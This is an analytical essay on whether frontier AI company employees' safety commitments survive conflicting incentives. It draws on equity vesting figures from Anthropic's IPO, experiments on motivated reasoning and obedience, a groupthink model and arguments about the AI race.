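# Can AI researchers' own safety commitments be relied on when company incentives conflict?

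## What the question means and what pulls against a safety commitment

Frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general AI models, employ many people who believe the technology could do great harm. Many of these employees have made a safety commitment, a resolve to do or refuse certain things to prevent harm from AI, even when that means giving something up. The companies also publish their own commitments. But the same employees often own shares in their company, build their careers there and care what their colleagues think of them. These interests are usually better served when the company moves fast. The question is whether outsiders can rely on the employees' commitment when it conflicts with those interests.

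Suppose a researcher who tests models before release gets results suggesting that a new model helps users with a dangerous task more often than the company's rules allow. The launch is three weeks away, and her manager considers the results borderline. She will receive the first part of her share grant in three months. She can let the matter go, argue with her manager, refuse to sign the test report, write to the board, resign, or talk to someone outside the company. Every option except the first puts something of hers at risk. Nobody has threatened her or offered her a bribe, and she means what she has said about safety.

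### Meaning it and doing it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) gives an influential account of what it means to endorse one's own motives. People have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug but also want not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt called this kind of desire about a desire a second-order volition, and he thought that having such volitions makes someone a person rather than a creature that follows whichever urge is strongest.

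Christine Korsgaard developed a related idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it really gives her a reason to act. The person answers by consulting her practical identity, which is the description under which she values herself, such as scientist, parent, friend, or someone who went into AI to make it safe. Her obligations come from what that identity rules out. Reflective endorsement means holding a value or commitment that one still approves of after examining it and one's reasons for it. The researcher in the example passes this test easily.

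She may still let the launch go ahead, just as Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug despite endorsing abstinence. Korsgaard's subtler point is that an identity can survive a few violations, and people know it. A researcher could therefore make an exception for "just this launch" and go on being who she was.

A researcher can sincerely value safety without reliably acting on that value. Her commitment is a dependable safeguard only if she keeps it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Suppose she faces a hundred safety decisions in a year. Ninety-five require no sacrifice, such as adding a test or reporting a bug, and she does the right thing in all of them. The other five require a large sacrifice, and she does the right thing in one. Her record is 96%, and her colleagues would vouch for her, but she does the right thing in only 20% of the cases where people need a safeguard. These made-up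 figures show why a long record of good conduct is weak evidence of reliability if most of the decisions were easy. Conversely, an employee who doesn't care about safety can be perfectly reliable if a law or contract makes compliance the easy choice.

### Equity

Equity is the easiest of the three incentives to measure. AI companies pay a large part of their staff's income in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. Employees earn the grant by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Vesting usually starts with a waiting period, the "cliff", and anyone who leaves before it ends gets nothing.

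Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options at $1.30 a share when he joined in 2024 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest over the next three years at about 292,000 options a month. At the $83 a share that investors paid in November 2026, each further month of work is worth about $24 million to him before tax. Few researchers have grants anywhere near that large. Some people at Anthropic may reach their first vesting date after six months rather than a year, according to Jacob Coxon, who left two months before his (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

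Suppose the researcher in the example has 40,000 shares on Rao's schedule and is three months from her cliff. If she leaves now, or the company dismisses her, she loses the 10,000 shares about to vest, worth $830,000 at the same price. After the cliff, about 830 more shares vest each month for three years, worth about $69,000 a month, so leaving at any point in those years still means giving up unvested shares.

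Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, but a tender offer, which is an arranged sale, lets staff turn some of them into cash. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer for about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share, open to selected shareholders including current and former employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Someone who sold 10,000 shares in that offer got about $259,000, while investors paid $830,000 for the same number seven months later.

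A public listing gives staff a much larger market in which to sell their shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including options and other claims that can become shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A lock-up restricts sales by most existing holders for up to 180 days, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and a further 35% after the 2026 results come out.

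Vesting discourages researchers from leaving or doing something that gets them fired, because they would lose their unvested equity. A lock-up gives them a financial reason not to hurt the share price, even after they resign, because they still hold stock they can't sell. A researcher who quietly quits after her vesting cliff keeps what has vested, but if she publishes her test results on the way out, she may reduce the value of her own holdings and those of her friends at the company.

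A figure that circulated in November put Anthropic staff's holdings at $44 million each. NDTV Profit, in *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), showed that it comes from adding 1.77 billion shares under option to 1.03 billion restricted units, multiplying by $83, and dividing by 5,300 employees. The figure is an average of a very uneven distribution. It doesn't account for tax or the average option's exercise price of $2.91, although the exercise price would reduce the $232 billion total by only about $5 billion. It also leaves out shares that staff already own outright.

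The split between vested and unvested equity matters more here than the average. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, leaving $46 billion unvested. NDTV Profit reported that the service condition on the restricted units was still unmet at the listing. Those units were worth about another $85 billion at the offer price. By this rough arithmetic, more than half of the pool still depended on employees staying.

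Estimates of individual wealth are much less reliable. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites CNBC's count of at least 400. Anthropic's filing does not break holdings down by person, and Reuters could not verify Hill's model. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the monthly cost per employee above $100,000, but a company's average cost across its whole staff is a poor guide to what a typical researcher takes home.

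OpenAI's staff holdings are even harder to establish, because the company is private and need not publish them. Its last completed funding round with a reported price valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, according to the aggregator site Your AI Reference (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the company was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It had not completed that round, so $1.25 trillion is an asking price, and a listing in the first half of 2027 is only a plan.

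This money may discourage staff from leaving. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that Anthropic had lost very few staff and that the cost of leaving had put people off, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. That is one businessman's impression, and low turnover has other explanations, such as people liking their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the safety mission, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

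Selling shares in a tender offer may, however, give a researcher some independence, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign when someone with a mortgage and no savings can't. Some shareholders also plan to give most of the money away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity, as Fore noted. Such pledges weaken the selfish motive, though a person who plans to fund charities with her shares still wants them to be worth a lot.

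Shareholders lose money if their company causes a disaster, so equity gives them some reason to be careful, but not enough. A shareholder can lose at most the value of her shares, however many other people are hurt, while a delayed launch almost certainly costs the company money right away. Equity therefore encourages caution about accidents that would embarrass the company next quarter, but much less caution about harms that are unlikely, distant or borne by other people.

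### Career and status

Researchers also have a career incentive, which has no set dollar value. Promotion depends largely on managers, and a manager who wants a launch may also write the researcher's review. References matter more than in most fields because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and their senior people tend to know one another. A reputation for delaying releases could hurt a researcher's chances at her next interview, though it might help her with an employer that values caution.

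Access to computing power is an incentive peculiar to this field. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal, and no university has access to anything close to that. A researcher who leaves loses the machines and often the models, and so can no longer do certain kinds of safety research. This makes the career incentive hard to distinguish from the safety commitment. A researcher who thinks "I should stay, because I can do more good from inside" may be right, but someone who just didn't want to give up the job would think the same thing.

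Status influences people in smaller ways, but every day. People like being close to work they think will matter to history and being included when others discuss it. They also want the respect of colleagues they admire. When a team has worked for months towards a release, a person who objects in the last week loses some of that respect, whether or not she turns out to be right.

Status can also favour safety. If the most respected people at a company are the careful ones, researchers gain standing by raising an alarm. But hiring for idealism doesn't remove the problem. Fore wrote that Anthropic has tried to favour candidates who care about the work more than the money. Such people should be less influenced by when their equity vests, but they are probably more influenced by the risk of losing their place in the mission.

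### Who decides

The researcher can object to the launch, but she almost never decides whether it happens. In a frontier AI company, the chief executive and a few senior managers set release dates and approve releases. The board of directors appoints and can remove the chief executive. Investors supply the capital and normally elect directors. Staff build and test the model, and they can influence decisions by persuading people, withholding work, or leaving.

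Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a less usual arrangement: a trust that elects a majority of the directors, a founders' share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and a class of employee shares that votes on only a few. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees therefore have some formal power as a group, but a single researcher with a worrying test result has hardly any.

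The people who decide are also under pressure. Anthropic has $69.8 billion in spending commitments due within twelve months, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that quarter, so a delayed model would not bankrupt the company. But managers who have signed contracts that large are counting on revenue from the next model, and when the researcher asks for a month's delay, she is asking them to give up some of it.

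### Four steps from conviction to decision

A conviction protects other people only if it gets all the way to the decision. The person has to notice the danger, judge it serious, and act, and then the act has to change what the company does. Give each step an assumed chance of success, on the condition that the earlier ones have already succeeded:

| Step | Assumed chance | Chance of getting this far |
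|---|---|---|
| She notices the danger | 0.8 | 80% |
| She judges it serious | 0.7 | 56% |
| She acts on the judgement | 0.3 | 16.8% |
| Her act changes the decision | 0.2 | about 3.4% |

These numbers are invented and only illustrate how moderate weaknesses multiply. No single step looks hopeless, but the whole chain works only about one time in thirty.

A more sincere commitment would help, but only up to a point. Suppose the researcher always acted once she judged a danger serious. The third number would go from 0.3 to 1, and the total would more than triple, to 11.2%. Her commitment would still fail in almost nine cases out of ten, because she sometimes misses or misjudges the danger and because the people who decide mostly don't listen. Even if she were perfect at the first three steps, the total would be only 20%, which is the chance that her acting makes a difference and doesn't depend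 on her character.

This kind of calculation is a little suspect, because anyone can make an outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. It also counts only cases in which someone stops a launch that is already under way. Convictions may matter more earlier, when a researcher who cares about safety builds a better test or talks a colleague out of a bad design, so that nobody ever proposes the dangerous launch. A company full of such people could be a good deal safer than the 3.4% figure implies.

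A company also has more than one researcher. If ten people each had an independent 3.4% chance of stopping the launch, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 29%. That figure is probably too high, because the ten hold the same stock, see the same test results, and take their objections to the same few managers. Whatever makes one fail will probably make most of the others fail too.

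## How pay, career and status change what a researcher believes is safe

The researcher with the worrying test results has to judge how serious they are before she decides whether to speak up. The launch date, her shares and her colleagues' good opinion can influence that judgement too. If they do, she will sincerely conclude that the results are borderline and sign the report. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one has an interest in, usually without noticing. Unlike a researcher who keeps quiet out of fear, she doesn't realise that anything is wrong, so she has nothing to report and can truthfully say that she still stands by her safety commitment.

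Suppose the company's limit is 10 successes in 100 attempts at a dangerous task, and the model succeeds 12 times. A researcher might ask whether the grader was too generous, or whether two of the answers contained anything a user couldn't find online. Those are fair questions, but if the model had succeeded 8 times, she probably wouldn't have looked for successes the grader had missed. Checking only the unwelcome results lowers the score, even if she does each check honestly.

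### Taking a side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The experimenters gave two people the same file, assigned one to be the plaintiff claiming $100,000 and the other the defendant, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, the outcome was the award a judge had made after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy. Plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants', and each side's view of what would be fair also favoured itself. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

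The participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating to the experimenters, so they presumably believed their guesses. Much of the effect seems to come from how people read the file. In a 1995 version, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer told some pairs which side they were on before they read it, and others afterwards. Among pairs who knew their sides first, 28% failed to settle and the guesses differed by about $18,600, compared with 6% and about $6,900 among those who learned their sides after reading.

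Timing mattered in the same way when the incentive was a commission. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), participants recommended investments to a client and were offered a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission before they looked at the investments gave biased advice more often than those who learned about it after privately evaluating them. Their beliefs about the investments also shifted, so they weren't just lying for the money. Advisers apparently needed some way to justify the paid recommendation to themselves, since the bias persisted when the justification was weak but disappeared when the experimenters removed every justification.

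Silvia Saccardo, one of the experimenters, suggested delaying news of the commission and leaving less room for judgement, according to Carnegie Mellon University. An AI company can't delay news of equity, because a researcher learns about her shares when she gets the job offer, often years before she sees the test results. She is therefore always like the participants who knew about the reward first. The company could still have her fix the pass mark and the method of analysis before anyone runs the test, when she wouldn't yet know which excuse would produce the pass she wants.

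Bias isn't always accidental, and some people seem to want the chance to distort their own beliefs. In *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020) ran experiments with 6,500 participants, including financial and legal professionals, and let advisers choose between conditions that made this distortion easier or harder. More than 40% preferred the easier condition, even when they had to give something up for it. But a majority didn't choose it, so if a company offered staff a way to guard against their own bias, some might accept.

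A role can bias what people believe even when they aren't paid for it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case or acted as judges. In most semesters, they learned their role no more than 40 minutes before predicting the outcome. Over half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The students had no client and no fee, and they made their predictions after the argument was over. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because someone who has dropped a role no longer has a motive, but the distinction matters little to a person relying on the prediction.

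### Professionals and real money

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested experienced professionals, who might be harder to sway than law students. They gave 139 working auditors five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

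An auditor's job resembles the researcher's, since both judge whether something a company wants to put out meets a standard. The measured effect on auditors was modest, with the share of accounts they refused to approve falling from 79% to 71%, or by about a tenth. If the researcher's chance of judging a danger serious also fell by a tenth, from 0.7 to 0.63, the chance that her conviction changes the launch decision would drop from 3.4% to 3.0%. But the auditors were responding to a line in a questionnaire about an imaginary client, which is a much weaker influence than three years at a company, and nobody knows how much larger the effect of actually working there is.

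In a second experiment, the same researchers tested what people believe in private. They put 112 people in groups of four, each made up of the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser for each. After reporting publicly to their clients, the advisers wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenters saw. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

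The experimenters also paid some advisers a flat fee and others a share of the client's result, and gave others the hope of future business. Moore and colleagues found that the pay scheme had no significant effect on the advisers' private estimates, while being on one side had a large effect. This suggests that taking away a researcher's shares would not make her neutral, because she would still be on the team, and that the pledges some Anthropic shareholders have made to give away their equity solve less of the problem than one might hope. But pay may still matter. The experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions and the sums were a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The commission that Gneezy and colleagues offered did change beliefs.

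None of these participants had much at stake. In "Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied people with far more to lose. They traced the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into bonds. If these managers had known in 2004–2006 that their bonds rested on a housing bubble, they would have had good reason to sell their homes, or at least to put off buying bigger ones. The researchers compared them with stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and lawyers who didn't work in property. On average, the managers neither sold ahead of the crash nor held back from buying, and some groups bought especially aggressively.

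These managers put their own money into housing, which suggests that they believed their sales pitch. If they had knowingly sold bad bonds, they would still have protected their own savings. The study can't show where the belief came from. Optimists about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance, and large bonuses help people buy houses whatever they think of the market. Families also choose homes for schools and commutes. And these were mid-level managers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what chief executives knew.

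### When colleagues ignore the same bad news

The economist Roland Bénabou showed in "Groupthink" (2013) how ignoring bad news can spread through a group. In his model, people work on a shared project and care about how it turns out. They also care about how the future looks in the meantime, because hope is pleasant and dread isn't. When bad news arrives, each person either faces it or puts it out of mind, and then decides whether to keep working. Each person's payoff from the project is

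V × [a × own work + (1 − a) × average work of the others]

V is the project's value, which is H if the project is good and −L if it is harmful. Work is 1 if the person carries on and 0 if they stop, and a is the share of the outcome that depends on their own work. The cost of carrying on is c, and s is the weight given to hope or dread relative to the outcome itself.

Suppose the news is bad and a fraction k of her colleagues ignore it. If she faces it, she stops working, but the others still cause her a loss of (1 − a)kL, and dreading it costs her a further s(1 − a)kL. If she ignores it, she enjoys hope worth sH and pays c. Later she suffers the others' damage plus her own share, aL. The difference between the two is

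Gain from denial = s[H + (1 − a)kL] − c − aL

This simplified version leaves out discounting and assumes that she fully believes her own story. With H = 5, L = 10, a = 0.2, c = 1 and s = 0.3, the payoffs are:

| Colleagues ignoring the news | If she faces it | If she ignores it | Gain from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Half | −5.2 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| All | −10.4 | −9.5 | 0.9 |

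Denial becomes the better choice once more than 62.5% of her colleagues are in denial. Everyone would be better off if they all faced the news, with a payoff of 0 instead of −9.5. But nobody wants to be the only one who faces it, because she would see the damage coming and be unable to stop it.

Her colleagues' denial makes denial more attractive to her only if L is positive, that is, if carrying on with a bad project does harm. If a disappointing project still did some good, her colleagues' persistence would make the truth easier to bear. The condition is stricter for someone who knows that she tends to explain bad news away, since she can't fully trust her own optimism. Denial is then more tempting when everyone is in denial than when she is alone in it only if (1 − a)L > (1 − q)(H + L), where q is the probability that a project is good. With q = 0.95, this holds easily in the example,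 and the gain when everyone is in denial falls only from 0.9 to about 0.7.

In the model, an AI company employee who cares only about her shares may see no loss in a reckless launch that makes money, so she has nothing to deny. An employee who dreads a catastrophe has a large L, and her colleagues' denial affects her most. In a company with several thousand employees, one person's share of the outcome, a, is close to zero, and her salary compensates her for her effort, so she loses almost nothing by ignoring bad news. Bénabou also found that both denial and realism spread from leaders to subordinates, because subordinates' fortunes depend more on their leaders' choices than leaders' fortunes depend on theirs.

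These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured s or L for AI researchers, and an outsider can't use the model to determine whether a particular group of optimists is in denial or right.

### Better us than them

AI staff describe bleaker beliefs than the model might lead one to expect. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations in which she asked researchers at frontier AI companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. They kept building AI anyway, some because they were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, and some because they wanted to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed. Others thought the technology was coming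 whatever anyone did.

These researchers still thought AI could cause harm, but the last group held the convenient belief that their own work makes no difference to that harm. This is close to the replacement argument, that refusing changes nothing because someone else would do the work. Sun's account is one journalist's impression of conversations that nobody else can check, and she was asking about jobs rather than catastrophe. She also described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, although technical safety work seemed less affected. Someone who concludes that a model is dangerous may therefore lose status for that view even before acting on it.

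Some people recognise a danger and fail to act on it, rather than persuading themselves that their work is safe. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, repeats a remark that a senior employee at an AI start-up made to *The New Yorker*. He put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%, and said he kept working on it because "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

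Some people who take the danger seriously hold a more respectable belief, that their company must stay ahead because its rivals are worse. There is a good case for this. A careful company with the best models can study dangers that appear only in such models. It can show that safeguards are affordable, and governments are more likely to listen to it. If it reaches a dangerous stage first, it can use some of its lead time for testing.

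Suppose a careful company would have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and its rivals a 10% chance. If the careful company competes and has an even chance of winning the race, the overall risk is 7%. If it drops out, the risk is 10%, so on these invented figures it should compete. But competing may also leave everyone less time for testing. If that raised both risks by half, to 6% and 15%, the overall risk would be 10.5%, and the company would do better to stay out. Competing lowers the overall risk only if it raises both risks by less than about 43%.

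So the belief depends on how much worse the rivals are and how much the extra competition speeds everyone up. Both are hard to measure, which makes it easy to find the kind of justification that Gneezy's advisers needed. If the staff at each of four companies believe that theirs is the most responsible, at least three of the groups are wrong, however sincere they are.

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than their makers. His *Principles for the AGI Race* defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it is better for you to win than for someone else to. He thinks some companies would probably be more responsible than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. He asks anyone who races to write down in advance what would make them stop, to keep checking how close their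 rivals really are, and to seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. These requests are useful tests of the belief that it is better for you to win, because someone who holds it because of the evidence should be able to say what evidence would change her mind.

Saunders doubts that the builders can apply such tests to themselves. People who have put a lot of time into building something and making it safe, he writes, "can't be trusted to really think critically" about its possible downsides, because it is hard to hold both thoughts at once. His argument covers safety staff as well as the engineers who make models more capable, since a researcher who has spent a year on a safeguard wants it to work. Saunders therefore wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in high-risk decisions, and independent reviewers to check the case for going ahead.

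"Can't" is too strong, because Saunders noticed what he took to be warning signs while he was still at OpenAI, and he argued there for stricter limits on releases. Outsiders are also biased. A well-known critic of AI companies has a reputation to protect, for example, and outsiders usually know less about the models. But for his argument to work, it is enough that outsiders don't all want the same answer, even if they are no wiser than insiders.

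He also suggests that the benefits of a risky action should exceed the costs by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, because the calculation may be wrong. The experiment with the advisers supports this, since the sellers' advisers valued the same company about 1.8 times as highly as the buyers' advisers did. A bias of that size would easily make a bad bet look 10% better than break-even, but it wouldn't make the benefits look ten times as large as the costs.

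### What introspection can detect

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on the risk that AI systems will seek power, published an essay examining his motives for leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He considered how working at Anthropic might distort his views and limit what he said. He put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or higher, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for preventing that. He wasn't sure joining was the right decision, but he joined because he thought the work could help.

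This is about as careful as self-examination gets, and it meets the definition of reflective endorsement because he looked hard at his reasons and still approved of the choice. The experiments suggest that such self-examination can reveal a bias without revealing its size. The advisers in the company-valuation experiment knew that their role had influenced them, and rated their own bias at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

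Warning people about the bias doesn't help much either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an earlier experiment in which the three researchers told participants about the bias before the motorcycle negotiation. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded half of his students in two semesters to answer as neutral observers and found no detectable effect. Training on conflicts of interest may therefore help AI staff spot bias in other companies but not in themselves.

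A more demanding exercise did work. Babcock and colleagues asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The experiment had only 49 pairs, all business students, and their case file contained the weaknesses. A researcher worried about a new model has no complete file, so she can list the objections she knows about but not problems that would only show up in tests nobody has run.

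Carlsmith's essay resembles that exercise in that he set out the case against his own decision. He had also published risk estimates before he took the job. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10%. Readers can compare these figures with what he says as an employee, without relying on his introspection. His estimate hadn't fallen when he joined, but a comparison with his views after several years there would be more telling, since people can change gradually. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

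Working at an AI company can also make someone more worried about the technology. David Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023, sceptical of predictions of both triumph and doom, and led the team that wrote its safety documentation. When he resigned three years later, he could no longer rule out the arguments for catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo remarked that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. Robinson may have absorbed the belief that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which flatters an AI company but also makes its mistakes more alarming.

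We can infer little from one resignation and one essay about the thousands of people who publish neither. Direct data on AI staff are scarce, but companies could collect better data fairly cheaply. They could ask employees for anonymous risk estimates every few months and check whether the answers change as a vesting date or a launch approaches. They could also give two groups of researchers the same test results and tell only one group which model the company is about to release.

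## Do people act on their commitments when it costs them?

Even if the researcher doesn't explain her results away and concludes that the new model is dangerous, she still has to act on that judgement, which puts her job or her shares at risk. The 30% chance that she would, used in the four-step example, was invented. Experiments and workplace records give a better idea of how often people act on a moral judgement when doing so harms their own interests, although the evidence comes from students and from other industries.

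### An unethical request

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, put 149 students at VU University Amsterdam in a situation a little like hers. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a sensory deprivation study in Rome in which all six participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the experimenters had continued because stopping would have spoiled the data.

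He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked the participant to write a message to persuade the people they had named to take part. The message had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it couldn't mention any bad effects. He also said the participant might get paid work on later promotions.

The story was false, but the students believed it. The experimenter left each of them alone for three minutes to think, then for seven more in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a university research committee. Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14%) refused to write it but reported nothing, and 14 (9%) reported the study. Nine of those 14 also wrote the message and the other five refused, so 83% of all the students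 did what the experimenter asked.

The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. Fewer than 4% expected to write the message without reporting the study, 32% expected to refuse, and almost 65% expected to report it. When asked about the average student at their university, they predicted that only 19% would obey.

The students had little to lose by refusing. They could withdraw at any time without penalty and report the study anonymously. Most apparently went along because a man in authority expected it, and several said so afterwards. The AI researcher would face that kind of pressure from her manager even if she owned no shares.

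The experimenter noticed that most of the 21 who refused lost interest in what was going on around them and avoided talking to him. They would not write the message themselves, but they did nothing to stop him from asking someone else. Similarly, if a researcher only declines to sign a test report, her manager may find someone else to sign it.

Bocchiaro and colleagues also gave the students personality tests, which covered honesty and concern for others, and found no significant differences between those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. A company therefore can't assume that people it hires will speak up because they score well on such tests. But only 35 students refused or reported, and the researchers thought they would have needed more than 250 participants to detect differences reliably.

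Those 35 students are 23% of the total, a little below the invented 30%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some students may not have thought the study was seriously wrong, especially since a committee still had to approve it. The researcher has already decided that the model is dangerous, which should make her more likely to act than the average student, but she also has far more to lose.

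Behaviour varies a lot with the situation. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person who kept failing at a task. Only 30% followed the orders to the end. Participants had the victim in front of them and could stop at any comment. An AI researcher usually doesn't see the people a model might harm, and she may have to sign off only once.

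### Money against someone else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would give up money to spare someone else pain. They gave 20 people £20 each and told them that someone they had just met was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, the researchers multiplied whatever money was left by a random number between one and ten, so a participant could take home up to £200. Participants had felt a mild sample shock, and they watched the other person's hand react on what they thought was a live video.

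When keeping money meant that another person received real shocks, participants kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people read a short description of the choice and said they would keep an average of £1.53. Only 7% of them said they would keep any money at the other person's expense, but everyone in the real version kept some. The experimenters also surveyed 88 people, and 74% predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

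The participants did care about the other person. They spent £7.48 on average, and if all ten multipliers were equally likely, each pound would have been worth £5.50 at the end. They therefore gave up about £41 in expected winnings to spare a stranger some pain, but they mostly settled for weaker shocks. Commitments at work may often fail in the same way. The researcher could sign the report and add a paragraph about her concerns, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than refusing and would let her feel that she had done something.

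FeldmanHall and colleagues also ran a version in which 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people did when the money and shocks were real, so going through the decisions in detail seems to matter more than whether the money is real. The short description also asked people to choose between spending the £20 and keeping it, whereas the other versions split that choice into 20 small ones, and people find it easier to make many slightly selfish choices than a single completely selfish one.

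The groups were small, but the result suggests a better way to find out what AI staff would do. If a company asks them whether they would refuse to approve a dangerous model, they will probably give answers that make them look good. The company might learn more by having them rehearse a fictional launch with borderline results, an impatient manager and equity that vests in three months.

### Stock options and silence

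Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from companies that got caught. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies misreporting their accounts granted ordinary employees more stock options than comparable companies did, and more than they granted in other years.

In a study of 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, those that granted more stock options were more likely to avoid a whistleblower. According to the finance magazine CFO, companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options worth 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did. Fortune (2017) reported this as a 78% difference.

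Options could plausibly keep people quiet, because they can lose value faster than shares. An employee with options to buy shares at $50 could make $10 on each option when the shares trade at $60. If news of a fraud cut the share price by 20%, to $48, she would make nothing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud.

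Anthropic's options lose less of their value when the share price falls, because the average holder can buy shares for a small fraction of their market price. A 20% fall would cost that holder about a fifth of the options' value, roughly the same proportion a shareholder would lose. If the shares fell 20% from the listing price, the researcher's 40,000 shares would lose about $664,000, although a worrying test result might move the share price far less than a fraud would.

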